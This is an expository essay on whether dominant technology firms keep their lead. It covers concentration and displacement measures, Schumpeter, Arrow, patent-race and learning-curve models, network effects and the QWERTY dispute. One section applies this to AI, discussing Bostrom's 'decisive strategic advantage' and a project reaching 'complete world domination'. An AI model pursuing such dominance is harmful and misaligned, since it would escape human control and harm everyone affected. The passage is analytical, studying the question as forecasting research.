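# Do dominant technology firms keep their lead? The economic evidence and what it says about an early lead in AI

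## Market leadership, how it is measured, and why it matters for AI

A market leader is the firm with the largest share of sales in a defined market. Some leading technology firms keep that position for decades, and others lose it within a few years. Economists have argued about the reasons for most of a century, partly because the answer affects how strictly governments should police large firms. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have taken up the question because they want to know whether a company or an AI system with an early lead would be likely to keep it.

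Whether a firm counts as a market leader depends heavily on how the market is defined. A publisher with 80 percent of the sales of printed encyclopedias leads that market, but it may be a minor firm in a market that includes all reference works, including websites. Many studies also use "leaders" to mean the four largest firms in an industry rather than only the largest.

### Size at one moment

Concentration is the share of a market, or of a whole economy, that its largest firms hold at one moment. Suppose six firms sell harbour cranes, with 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 percent of sales. The simplest measure, the four-firm concentration ratio, is the sum of the four largest shares, here 40 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 85 percent. Elizabethtown College's *Lecture 19* calls any market above 60 percent a "tight oligopoly", meaning that a few firms control it.

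The other standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or Herfindahl index for short. It is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

For the crane market, that gives 1,600 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,450. The index is close to zero when a market has many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), treats a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

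Squaring gives extra weight to the biggest firm. Suppose the leading crane maker had 70 percent and six small rivals had 5 percent each. The four-firm ratio would still be 85, but the Herfindahl index would more than double, to 5,050.

### Staying on top

Neither number measures change over time. Size is also distinct from entrenchment, which is a leader's ability to keep its position against challengers. Two more invented industries show how widely the two can differ.

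In scheduling software, one firm has 90 percent of sales and ten small firms have 1 percent each. Every five years, a newcomer with a better program takes over that 90 percent share. In cement, the same four firms have each had 25 percent of sales for as long as anyone remembers.

| | Scheduling software | Cement |
|---|---|---|
| Four-firm ratio | 93% | 100% |
| Herfindahl index | 8,110 | 2,500 |
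| Average yearly chance that a leader loses its place | 20% | 0% |

An official who looked at the Herfindahl index for a single year would worry about software, but a firm trying to enter a market would much rather compete with the software firm than with the established cement firms.

The bottom row of the table is the displacement rate: the yearly chance that a leading firm falls out of the leading group. Researchers often compute it over longer spans. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, ranked the firms in each industry by sales and estimated the likelihood that a top-four firm would no longer be in the top four after four years. Converting such a figure to a yearly rate takes one step. If 20 percent of leaders drop out over four years, 80 percent survive, and the yearly rate *d* solves (1 − *d*)⁴ = 0.8, which makes *d* about 5.4 percent. At that rate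 a leader can expect to stay for about 18 years. With a four-year figure of 10 percent the expected stay is about 38 years, so modest-looking differences in this statistic matter a great deal. (The conversion assumes that the chance is the same every year, which it may well not be.)

Measuring displacement from the top four can miss a change of leader, because a firm that falls from first place to second is still in the top four. It can also show frequent displacement when the leader hasn't changed, for example if the fourth and fifth firms swap places every year. A partial remedy is to also measure how often a lower-ranked firm leaps into the top four, a companion measure described in Kevin Michel's summary of the Bessen research.

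High profit margins are not a reliable sign that a leading firm is secure. A firm safe from challengers ought to be able to charge more, but Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups (the gap between price and cost) went together with *more* displacement of leaders. Their explanation is that markups mostly reflect competition over price at a given moment, which is different from rivalry through new technology.

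### What protects a leader and what unseats one

Economies of scale occur when cost per unit falls as output grows, often because a large fixed cost is spread over more sales. If a program costs $100 million to write and almost nothing to copy, a firm with ten million customers spends about $10 per customer, while a rival with one million customers spends about $100.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging service is the usual example. When the effect is strong enough, the market may tip, or move towards a single winner.

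Switching costs are the money, time or data that customers lose by moving to a rival. They can keep users on a product or standard even if a better one exists, which economists call lock-in. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, point out that switching costs, or methods that are hard to copy, can also discourage rivals from trying to overtake a leader, because they don't believe it can be done.

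A leader with money can also buy its challengers, sometimes to get their products or staff. Buying a challenger to shut down its product is what economists call a killer acquisition. Finally, patents, exclusive licences and technical standards that only the leader can meet keep rivals out for as long as the state enforces them.

New technology is the most dramatic threat to a leader's position. A platform shift is a change in the basic technology on which an industry's products run, such as the move from mainframes to personal computers, and it can make much of what a leader has built irrelevant. The leader may also have less reason than an outsider to develop the new product, because it would reduce the leader's existing profits. Economists call this the replacement effect.

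Imitation erodes a lead more slowly, through ordinary events such as engineers changing jobs, competitors taking products apart and patents expiring. Large firms may also see a change coming and still fail to act on it, because their budgets and their employees' careers are tied to existing customers.

According to OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, a 1950 act extended US merger law to mergers between firms at different levels of a supply chain and between firms in unrelated businesses. Regulators now use the Herfindahl index when they review mergers. In a highly concentrated market, the U.S. Department of Justice presumes that a merger will probably increase market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points. If the two crane makers with 10 percent each merged, the index would rise by 200 points, from 2,450 to 2,650, and the firms would have to rebut that presumption.

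### Schumpeter's claim

The classic argument that leaders fall comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Schumpeter was answering the view that big business had destroyed competition and was holding back progress. He replied that the supposed golden age of perfect competition had never existed, that output growth had not slowed since big firms spread in the 1890s, and that the goods that had improved most came largely from those firms.

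Schumpeter's *Creative Destruction* (1950), two chapters of the book that circulate separately, argues that the competition that matters comes from a new product, technology, source of supply or form of organisation, and that it threatens the existence of established firms, not just their margins. Economists had been studying how firms compete on price while products and methods stay fixed. Small shops in a neighbourhood can tacitly agree to keep prices up, and another small shop won't change much, but department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets ruin them. Schumpeter called this process creative destruction and thought that even the threat of it would discipline a firm with no visible competitor.

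Schumpeter held that the power to exploit customers at will rarely lasts long "unless buttressed by public authority". This is narrower than the common summary, "monopolies are temporary", because he thought a firm could remain the only seller for decades, though as a rule only if it did not behave like a monopolist. In manufacturing especially, "a monopoly position is in general no cushion to sleep on", and a firm keeps it by staying alert. A leader that lasted forty years by constantly improving its products would therefore fit the theory.

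Schumpeter also defended many of the practices that critics wanted to ban. He argued that patents, secrecy, long contracts, spare capacity and even financial control of competitors could give a firm enough security to make a risky investment, much as brakes let cars go faster. Newcomers attacking an industry needed this protection too. This makes it harder to sort forces into those that help incumbents and those that hurt them, because a patent can also protect the firm that is about to displace the leader.

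Schumpeter's argument has an obvious weakness as a guide to how long leaders last, because it gives no figure. He wanted people to judge the process over "decades or centuries", and he added in the 1942 book that the revolutions come in rushes, separated by comparative quiet. A decade in which a leader goes undisturbed is therefore weak evidence against the theory. This account of the timing may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

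*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the descriptions of technology in companies' annual filings with the patented inventions of other firms, and counts a company as more exposed to creative destruction the closer the match. Greater exposure was associated with significant falls in profit, and with lower revenue, employment and capital. These findings support the mechanism, at least as a correlation. They don't establish how often market leaders fall, because a firm can lose profit and still lead its market.

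### The question about AI

A capability lead is the distance between the best AI system and its nearest rival, measured in performance or in the time the rival needs to catch up. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether such a lead could become permanent. Bostrom called the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

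Whether an AI project gains a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead of the others it is, and Bostrom's central point was that faster progress widens the capability gap between a leader and a follower who stays the same number of months behind. If the follower is always six months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 when capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. The gap would shrink if ideas spread quickly to competitors or if a government stepped in and took the leader's gains.

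*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect that the first developer of AI that automates AI research will gain a lead no one can close, and that military superiority will follow. The paper quotes a forecast about market leadership from a pitch deck in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

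Others expect AI to spread as earlier technologies have. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually diffuse, at least through sale or lease, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes a similar view, that other projects will always be only slightly behind and will form coalitions against the frontrunner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that perhaps no single step up in capability would be decisive.

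These claims about how technological leads behave can't be checked against direct cases, because nobody has ever achieved complete world domination. Grace proposed looking for decisive advantages at a smaller scale. Markets are the obvious place to look because there are thousands of them, with dated sales figures and rivals who badly want to catch up, and the leading AI developers are mostly firms. However, Korinek and Vipra (2024) report an active debate among economists over whether earlier technologies are useful analogies for AI at all.

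### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists can use a model to work out exactly which conditions would let a leader pull away and which would let a follower catch up, but they need data to tell whether a real industry meets those conditions. Statistics on market shares and rankings show how often leaders of any sort have fallen, which gives a base rate. They are much weaker evidence about causes, since a firm that stays on top for thirty years may have done so by making better products or by buying the rivals that made them.

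Histories of particular industries get closer to causes than market share data do, because a historian can follow what managers knew and when they acted. But the cases are not a representative sample, because people write about spectacular collapses and famous monopolies. Clayton Christensen built the theory of disruptive innovation largely from such cases. The theory describes products that start out worse on the usual measures, serve a neglected group of customers, improve, and then take the main market. A fair test has to apply it to cases that Christensen did not pick.

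Researchers can learn from acquisition records which challengers a leader bought and what happened to their products, but not what those challengers would have become if they had stayed independent. The best evidence on causes comes from experiments and from cases where a court or regulator took one advantage away from an incumbent, because researchers can compare the market before and after. These cases are rare, and each concerns one advantage in one market.

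Studying the AI market directly avoids the need for analogies to other markets, at least for questions about AI companies, but the evidence covers only the years since 2022. A leader with a 5.4 percent chance of being displaced each year has about an 80 percent chance of keeping its lead for four years, so four years without a change of leader would be weak evidence of entrenchment. Several changes of leader in that time would be considerably stronger evidence against it.

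## What economic models say about a leader's incentive and ability to stay ahead

Three well-known economic models lead to conflicting conclusions about whether a market leader has more reason to innovate than an outsider. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of this literature, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus what it would earn if it did not. The three models differ mostly in what the leader would earn if it did not invest.

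One invented example can illustrate all three. A single firm makes all of a country's water pumps. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy (200 − *p*) million pumps a year, and each pump costs $140 to make. The firm makes the most profit by charging $170. It then sells 30 million pumps and earns $30 on each, for a profit of $900 million a year. Someone might now invent a method that cuts the cost of a pump to $110.

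### A monopolist with no one to fear

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what such a method is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. With the new method, the pump monopolist would cut its price to $155, sell 45 million pumps and earn $2,025 million. It already earns $900 million without the method, so it would gain only $1,125 million.

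In a competitive industry, rivalry would hold the price at the old cost of $140, and customers would buy 60 million pumps. The inventor could charge manufacturers a royalty of $30 a pump, which is exactly what the method saves them, and collect 1,800. Arrow proved that the inventor's gain is always the larger one. If *P* and *P′* are the monopolist's profits before and after, *c* and *c′* the unit costs, and *x* the output of the competitive industry, then for an improvement of this size

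$$P' - P < (c - c')\,x$$

This inequality expresses the replacement effect.

Suppose instead that the method cuts the cost to $60. The best monopoly price is then $130, which is less than it costs to make a pump the old way, so the old method no longer limits what the new method's owner can charge. Economists call such an innovation drastic. It is worth 4,900 to an outsider and 4,000 to the monopolist. The difference equals the monopolist's old profit of 900, and Arrow showed that it never exceeds the old profit.

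Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in the monopolised market. He said that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own innovations, is closer to his competitive case. Most leading technology firms are in that position, so his result applies to them only with some adjustment. His result also concerns cheaper production. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can instead have more incentive to innovate than a competitive firm when the innovation is a new product, where the monopolist can keep selling the old product beside the new one.

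### Paying to keep a rival out

In Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 model, an outsider competes with the leading firm for a patent. The model works like an auction, and the firm willing to spend the most on research wins for certain. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) explains the reasoning in terms of what each side would bid.

If the challenger wins the patent on the $110 method, the market has two firms. If each chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, the price settles at $150. The challenger sells 40 million pumps and earns $1,600 million a year, while the incumbent, still using the old method, sells 10 million and earns $100 million. The challenger would pay up to $1,600 million a year for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to $1,925 million, the difference between the $2,025 million it earns as a monopolist if it wins the patent and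 the $100 million it earns if it loses.

In general, let *V* be the value of remaining a monopolist, and let *V_I* and *V_C* be what the incumbent and the challenger earn if the challenger gets in. The incumbent outbids the challenger when

$$V - V_I > V_C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad V > V_I + V_C$$

This normally holds, because two competitors drive down the price and together earn less than one monopolist. Economists call the result pre-emption. The old profit of 900, which weakened the monopolist's incentive in Arrow's model, no longer affects the incentive here because the incumbent loses it whoever wins.

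An incumbent might even buy a patent it has no use for. If the new method is only as good as the old one, a challenger who owned it would earn 400, and the incumbent's profit would fall from 900 to 400. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 500 to keep the challenger out. But if there are two such methods, the incumbent has to buy both at 400 each, and the total of 800 is more than the 500 it would gain by keeping its monopoly. With *N* such methods, Vickers finds that pre-emption pays only if *V* − *V_I* > *N* × *V_C*, where *V* is the monopoly profit and *V_I* and *V_C* are what the incumbent and challenger earn after entry. This condition is much harder to satisfy, and I think it is the most damaging qualification to the pre-emption result.

 

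Stephen Salant objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"* (1982) that a patent can be sold. In his model, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, because it can sell the patent to whoever values it most. Vickers replied that the objection holds only if the challenger is better at research than the incumbent and competition authorities would allow the sale. He thought they would rarely allow one that preserved a monopoly. An industry with several incumbents raises a different difficulty, because each would prefer that another pay to keep the entrant out.

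### When no one can be sure of winning

Research budgets do not buy inventions with certainty. In Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, spending more only raises a firm's success rate, which is roughly its chance of making the discovery in a given year. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent goes on collecting its old profit. Vickers gives the value of the race to the incumbent as

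$$\frac{\pi + x_I V + x_C V_I - k(x_I)}{x_I + x_C + r}$$

Here π is the old yearly profit, *x_I* and *x_C* are the success rates of the incumbent and the challenger, *k* is the cost of research and *r* is the interest rate. *V*, *V_I* and *V_C* are now lump sums, so at 10 percent interest, 2,025 a year forever becomes 20,250.

If both firms face the same research costs, the one that gains more from having the invention already, instead of still racing for it, invests more. Working out the best choice for each firm gives these yearly gains:

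- incumbent: (*rV* − π) + *x_C* (*V* − *V_I*)
- challenger: *rV_C* + *x_I V_C*

The first part of the incumbent's gain comes from Arrow's model. The second comes from Gilbert and Newbery's model and is weighted by how likely the challenger is to succeed. The figures for the pump example are below, where *x* is the other firm's success rate.

| | Cost falls to $110: incumbent | Cost falls to $110: outsider | Cost falls to $60: incumbent | Cost falls to $60: outsider |
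|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 1,125 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| Gilbert and Newbery | 1,925 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Reinganum | 1,125 + 19,250*x* | 1,600 + 16,000*x* | 4,000 + 49,000*x* | 4,900 + 49,000*x* |

For the smaller improvement, the incumbent faces little threat when discoveries are rare, so it invests less than the challenger. Once both success rates pass about 0.15, or roughly a one in seven chance each year, the threat outweighs the replacement effect and the incumbent invests more. For the drastic improvement, the incumbent's gain is 900 smaller than the challenger's at any success rate, so the challenger invests more.

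The challenger's edge can be small, though. Suppose a success rate of 0.08 costs 1,600 a year and the cost rises with the square of the rate. In the race for the drastic improvement, the challenger chooses a rate of about 0.080 and the incumbent about 0.073, and the challenger wins about 52 percent of the time. If research cost a fifth as much, the challenger's chance of winning would fall below 51 percent. A leader in this position cannot rely on pre-emption, but it still has a nearly even chance of keeping its place.

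Gilbert and Newbery answered that Reinganum had also changed the order of moves. In their model the incumbent can commit to a research budget that makes entry pointless, whereas in Reinganum's the two firms choose at the same time. Vickers concluded that both differences matter, and that no order of moves is fully satisfactory when each firm chooses its research effort only once.

### Costs that fall with experience

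A leader may also have lower costs simply because it has produced more. Economists have documented such learning by doing in aircraft, semiconductors, shipbuilding and several other industries. Sweeting, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers*, write the cost of a unit at experience level *e* as

$$c(e) = \kappa\,\rho^{\log_2 \min(e,\,m)}$$

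The starting cost is κ, and each doubling of experience multiplies the cost by ρ until experience reaches *m*. With κ = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the cost is 8 at the second level of experience, 6.4 at the fourth and 5.12 at the eighth. If learning stops at the fifteenth level (*m* = 15), a laggard that survives long enough will have the same costs as the leader.

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, asked whether an early lead would feed on itself in a market with two sellers. They defined increasing dominance as a situation in which the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. In a closely related model, used in Deng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power*, the leader's chance of winning it is

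$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(p_L - p_F)/\sigma}}$$

where *p_L* and *p_F* are the prices of the leader and the follower and σ measures how much buyers' tastes differ. The leader has increasing dominance whenever its price is lower. If σ is 1 and the leader is cheaper by 1, it wins 73 percent of sales.

A leader with lower costs may not charge a lower price, because it may take a bigger profit on each sale and the follower may sell at a loss to gain experience. Cabral and Riordan proved that increasing dominance occurs if firms care very little about future profits, or almost as much as they care about present ones. They also constructed intermediate cases where it does not occur.

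Whether the follower gives up matters more in the long run, because learning eventually stops. In the model that Sweeting and colleagues extend, the same costs and tastes can often lead to either of two outcomes, one in which both sellers survive and one in which fierce early price competition may drive one out for good. Large repeat customers can rule out the second outcome by giving some business to the weaker seller. In their leading example, the only possible outcome is that both sellers survive once each buyer expects to receive 15 percent of all buyers' future benefits, as it would in a market with six or seven equal regular customers.

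Buyers who can haggle over prices may have the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues find that moderate buyer bargaining power often strengthens the leader's incentive to win sales relative to the follower's, because the leader expects its lead to last longer. The effect of powerful customers therefore depends on whether they spread their orders across firms or only push for discounts.

### Research budgets that grow with the market

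It seems natural that a growing market should have room for more firms. If each firm has to pay a fixed set-up cost *F*, and customers spend a total of *S*, a standard model of competition in quantities gives each of *N* equal firms a profit of *S*/*N*² before set-up costs. Firms enter until that profit only just covers *F*, so

$$N = \sqrt{S/F}$$

With sales of 400 and a set-up cost of 25, the market has room for four firms. If sales grow to 1,600, it has room for eight.

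John Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs explains why this may not happen. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, and it is endogenous if the firm chooses its size, as with advertising or research. When the market grows, a better product is worth more, so the leading firms spend more on improving theirs. Newcomers then have to match a larger budget.

A short argument gives a lower limit on concentration. Let *F* now be the largest research budget in the industry. Suppose a firm that spent *K* times as much could earn a share *a* of all the industry's sales as profit, before paying for the research. If no firm finds this worthwhile, then *aS* ≤ *KF*. The firm that spends *F* must also have sales of at least *F* to pay for it, so its market share *s* satisfies

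$$s \ge \frac{F}{S} \ge \frac{a}{K}$$

Market size cancels out, so the minimum share is the same in a $1 billion market as in a $100 billion one. If doubling the largest budget would bring in profit equal to 30 percent of industry sales, the firm with that budget must have at least 15 percent of the market. If extra research wins few customers, *a* is small and the minimum share is too low to matter much.

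Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested his predictions more widely and confirmed most of them. Where firms competed through advertising or research, minimum concentration was higher and fell more slowly as markets grew. The theory implies a limit on how many large firms a market can hold, but it is little help in predicting which firms they will be. It would be consistent with the scheduling software industry described earlier, where a new firm became dominant every five years.

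### Races with more than one step

Technology usually improves through a series of innovations, so firms can see how far ahead or behind they are and adjust. In the step-by-step models of Philippe Aghion and co-authors, a follower has to match the leader's technology before it can pass it. A firm that is level with its rival compares the profit from being one step ahead with the profit from being level. A follower compares being level with being behind:

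- level firm's gain: π(ahead) − π(level)
- follower's gain: π(level) − π(behind)

The pump market shows how the intensity of competition affects these gains. Suppose two firms both make pumps for $140, and moving to the $110 method counts as one step. If they compete as mildly as in the earlier duopoly, each earns 400 while their costs are equal. A firm that moves ahead earns 1,600, a gain of 1,200. Its rival's profit drops to 100, but the rival would earn 900 by catching up, a gain of 800. A firm therefore has a reason to innovate both when it is level with its rival and when it is behind.

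If the two firms instead sell identical pumps, they undercut each other until one cannot go lower. When they are level, neither earns anything. The first to move ahead can charge just under $140 and earn almost 1,800, so both try very hard to do so. But a follower that catches up restarts the price war and still earns nothing, so its only gain is the chance to move ahead later. Fierce competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate but discourages a firm that has fallen behind.

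Vickers similarly found, in a model with a sequence of patents, that intense competition in the product market can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can produce frequent changes of leader. Tough price competition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a leader is about to fall.

The size of the gap matters too. In some models, past research adds up and a firm is certain to succeed once it has done enough. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in earlier models without uncertainty, an arbitrarily small advantage was enough to pre-empt a rival. If past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of success, no firm can get ahead before the discovery. Vickers also studied a race in which each step succeeds only with some probability. Both firms worked hardest when they were close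 and eased off once one had a lead, but the leader was then very likely to win.

A leader that eases off can also lose its lead. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm with a large stock of knowledge relies on it and cuts its research, while the follower spends more and catches up. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm that is far behind switches to a riskier method that, if it works, takes it past the leader in one jump. Making that method cheaper increases the follower's effort when the gap is large but reduces it when the gap is small, because falling behind then does less harm.

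### What to look for in a real market

These models point to facts that an observer could check, at least in principle.

| What to check | Favours the leader | Favours turnover |
|---|---|---|
| The old product after the innovation | It still limits the newcomer's price | It is worthless |
| Ways into the market | One, which the leader can buy or patent | Several, or new ones every year |
| Results of research | The biggest budget reliably wins | Luck matters, or a riskier route can skip steps |
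| Past experience | It lowers costs and rivals cannot copy it | Learning has levelled off, or the know-how is obsolete |
| Weaker sellers | They leave and do not return | Large customers keep them in business |
| Price competition between firms that are level | Fierce, so catching up earns little | Mild, so catching up pays |

Several of these facts are hard to establish in time. People may not know whether an innovation is drastic until the old product's sales have collapsed, and a market can have signs in both columns. The models also assume that managers recognise the choice they face and take the most profitable option. Network effects are another source of self-reinforcing leads, and they work through customers.

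Gilbert complained in 2006 that empirical studies rarely took account of the conditions the theory depends on. In a later exception, Mitsuru Igami estimated the replacement and pre-emption effects for makers of hard disk drives. For most industries, the available figures show how often leaders fell but not which of these conditions held.

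## Network effects and lock-in: the models and the disputed cases

Network effects can protect a leader against a better product, because customers value a product partly for its other users. The effect is direct when users want to reach each other, as telephone subscribers do. It is indirect when having many users attracts something else they want. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give the example of personal computers, where a model that sells well gets more software. They also mention foreign cars, which sold slowly at first because buyers knew their service networks were thin.

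In their model, a customer will pay *r* for the product by itself, plus an amount *v*(*y*) that rises with the number of users *y* the customer expects it to have. If the price is *p*, the customer picks the product with the largest value of

$$r + v(y) - p$$

and buys nothing if that figure is negative for every product.

### A better program that nobody adopts

Suppose 100 architecture firms exchange drawings and all use the same design program, which costs $200 a year. The program is worth $300 a year to a firm even if no other firm uses it, plus $10 for each other firm that does. A new program costs the same and is worth $500 a year without other users, but neither program can open the other's files.

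- Everyone stays with the old program: 300 + 990 − 200 = $1,090 per firm
- One firm moves alone: 500 + 0 − 200 = $300 for that firm
- Everyone moves: 500 + 990 − 200 = $1,290 per firm

Each firm would gain $200 a year if all of them moved, but a firm that moved alone would lose $790. If firms consider only current users, none will move until 40 others have.

The seller of the new program could offer discounts to the firms that switch first. The first firm would need a discount of $790, the next $770, and so on down to $10 for the fortieth. The total of $16,000 is less than the $20,000 a year that the whole group would gain, so a seller with enough money might find it worthwhile. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects in this way. This is less likely to work for a product that nobody owns, such as a keyboard layout, because nobody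 can collect the later profits.

Firms may also look ahead. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether an industry could get stuck with an old standard that every firm wanted to leave. They found that it could not if all firms have the same preferences and know it. The last firm will switch once all the others have. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it will switch once those before it have, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first.

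The result changes when firms are unsure what the others want. If the first architect expects either everyone or nobody to follow, switching is worthwhile only if the chance of everyone following is above about 80 percent. All 100 firms might want the new program and still wait. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking to each other can help firms coordinate, though less reliably when some prefer the old standard. Users may also split between several new products, one of the coordination failures that Farrell and Klemperer list in their survey of network effects and switching costs.

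In many markets, users arrive over several years. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that the first adopters of a new standard in such markets suffer most from incompatibility, which favours the old standard. But new users may also switch too readily, because they ignore the harm to existing users left on the old standard. The gradual arrival of users also means that an incumbent can keep an entrant out permanently with only a temporary price cut.

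### Expectations and compatibility

Katz and Shapiro assumed that customers guess how many people will use each product and firms then decide how much to sell. An outcome is an equilibrium only if the guesses turn out to be right, and more than one outcome can meet this condition.

Suppose two firms offer identical video-call services that cost nothing to supply. Without the network, the service is worth at most $10 to any customer, and there are a million customers for each dollar of value below that. An expected network of *y* million users adds 60*y*/(*y* + 20) dollars to the value for each customer, so 10 million users add $20 and 20 million add $30. A firm's price is then $10 plus the network value, minus $1 for every million customers the two firms serve in total.

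| | Users, firm A | Users, firm B | Profit, firm A | Profit, firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, customers expect a tie | 10 million | 10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Incompatible, customers expect A to win | 20 million | 0 | $400 million | 0 |
| Compatible | 15.5 million | 15.5 million | $240 million | $240 million |

If customers expect A to win, B would have to pay people $10 each to join. A's service is no better or cheaper than B's, so A wins only because customers expect it to. A reputation as the likely winner is therefore valuable in itself.

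Compatibility would reduce A's profit by $160 million and raise B's by $240 million. This illustrates Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility. B could pay A to agree, if the law allows it. Without a payment, A can veto a common standard, but it may not be able to stop an adapter, which one firm can build alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM machines.

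### How chance can pick the winner

A market can also tip without any forecast by customers, as Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses technology A or B for good. Half naturally favour A and half favour B. Suppose a customer's favourite is worth 10 and the other technology 7.5, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to the technology that he or she chose. One possible sequence is:

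| Arrival | Natural favourite | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 12.5 | 11 | A | 5 |

After the fifth arrival, A's lead is larger than the 2.5 difference in taste, so even customers who favour B choose A, and each of them adds to A's lead. If the same seven people had arrived in reverse order, A would be ahead by only one and either could still win.

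Until lock-in, the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives formulas for each technology's odds of winning. In this example, each technology starts with an even chance. A lead of one raises A's chance to 67 percent, and a lead of two to 83 percent.

Luck matters much less when tastes are strong and unevenly divided. If 60 percent of arrivals naturally favour A, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 77 percent. If the difference in taste is also 9.5 instead of 2.5, so that lock-in requires a lead of ten, A's chance rises to about 98 percent. The less popular technology therefore has a plausible chance of winning mainly when people care much more about matching others than about the products themselves.

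The winner may also be worse in the long run. Suppose every customer initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adoption of A adds 1 to its value and each adoption of B adds 3. Everyone chooses A, because no customer gains by being the first to choose B. After 20 adoptions A is worth 30 to the next customer, whereas B would have been worth 68 if those customers had chosen it. This result depends on Arthur's assumption that nobody owns either technology, because an owner of B could have subsidised the first few customers.

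### The QWERTY dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented the standard keyboard as a real case of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. Remington began making his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rivals were developing machines that did not need typebars. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

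In David's explanation, touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and people learned it on Remington's layout. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but trained typists could not easily unlearn one, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David called the result standardisation on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s on the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. The Navy reported that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

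Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found serious flaws in the Navy report comparing the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards. The groups of typists were not comparable. The report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first day to the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared averages over the first four and last four days, which makes any improvement look smaller. Dvorak was a naval officer at the time. In a 1956 government test, typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed.

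Later ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, as reported in *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay 2011). Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in these figures. Neil Kay replied that in an ordinary market a product 5 percent better would be expected to win, so its failure needs an explanation. At that advantage, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining needs about 2,100 hours of typing to recover the time. That is about a year for a full-time typist, but more than eight years for someone who types one hour each working day. Most trained users therefore had good reason to stay with QWERTY. Beginners have no old speed to regain, so retraining time doesn't explain why they still learn QWERTY. Shared keyboards may be one reason, and an advantage too small to notice may be another.

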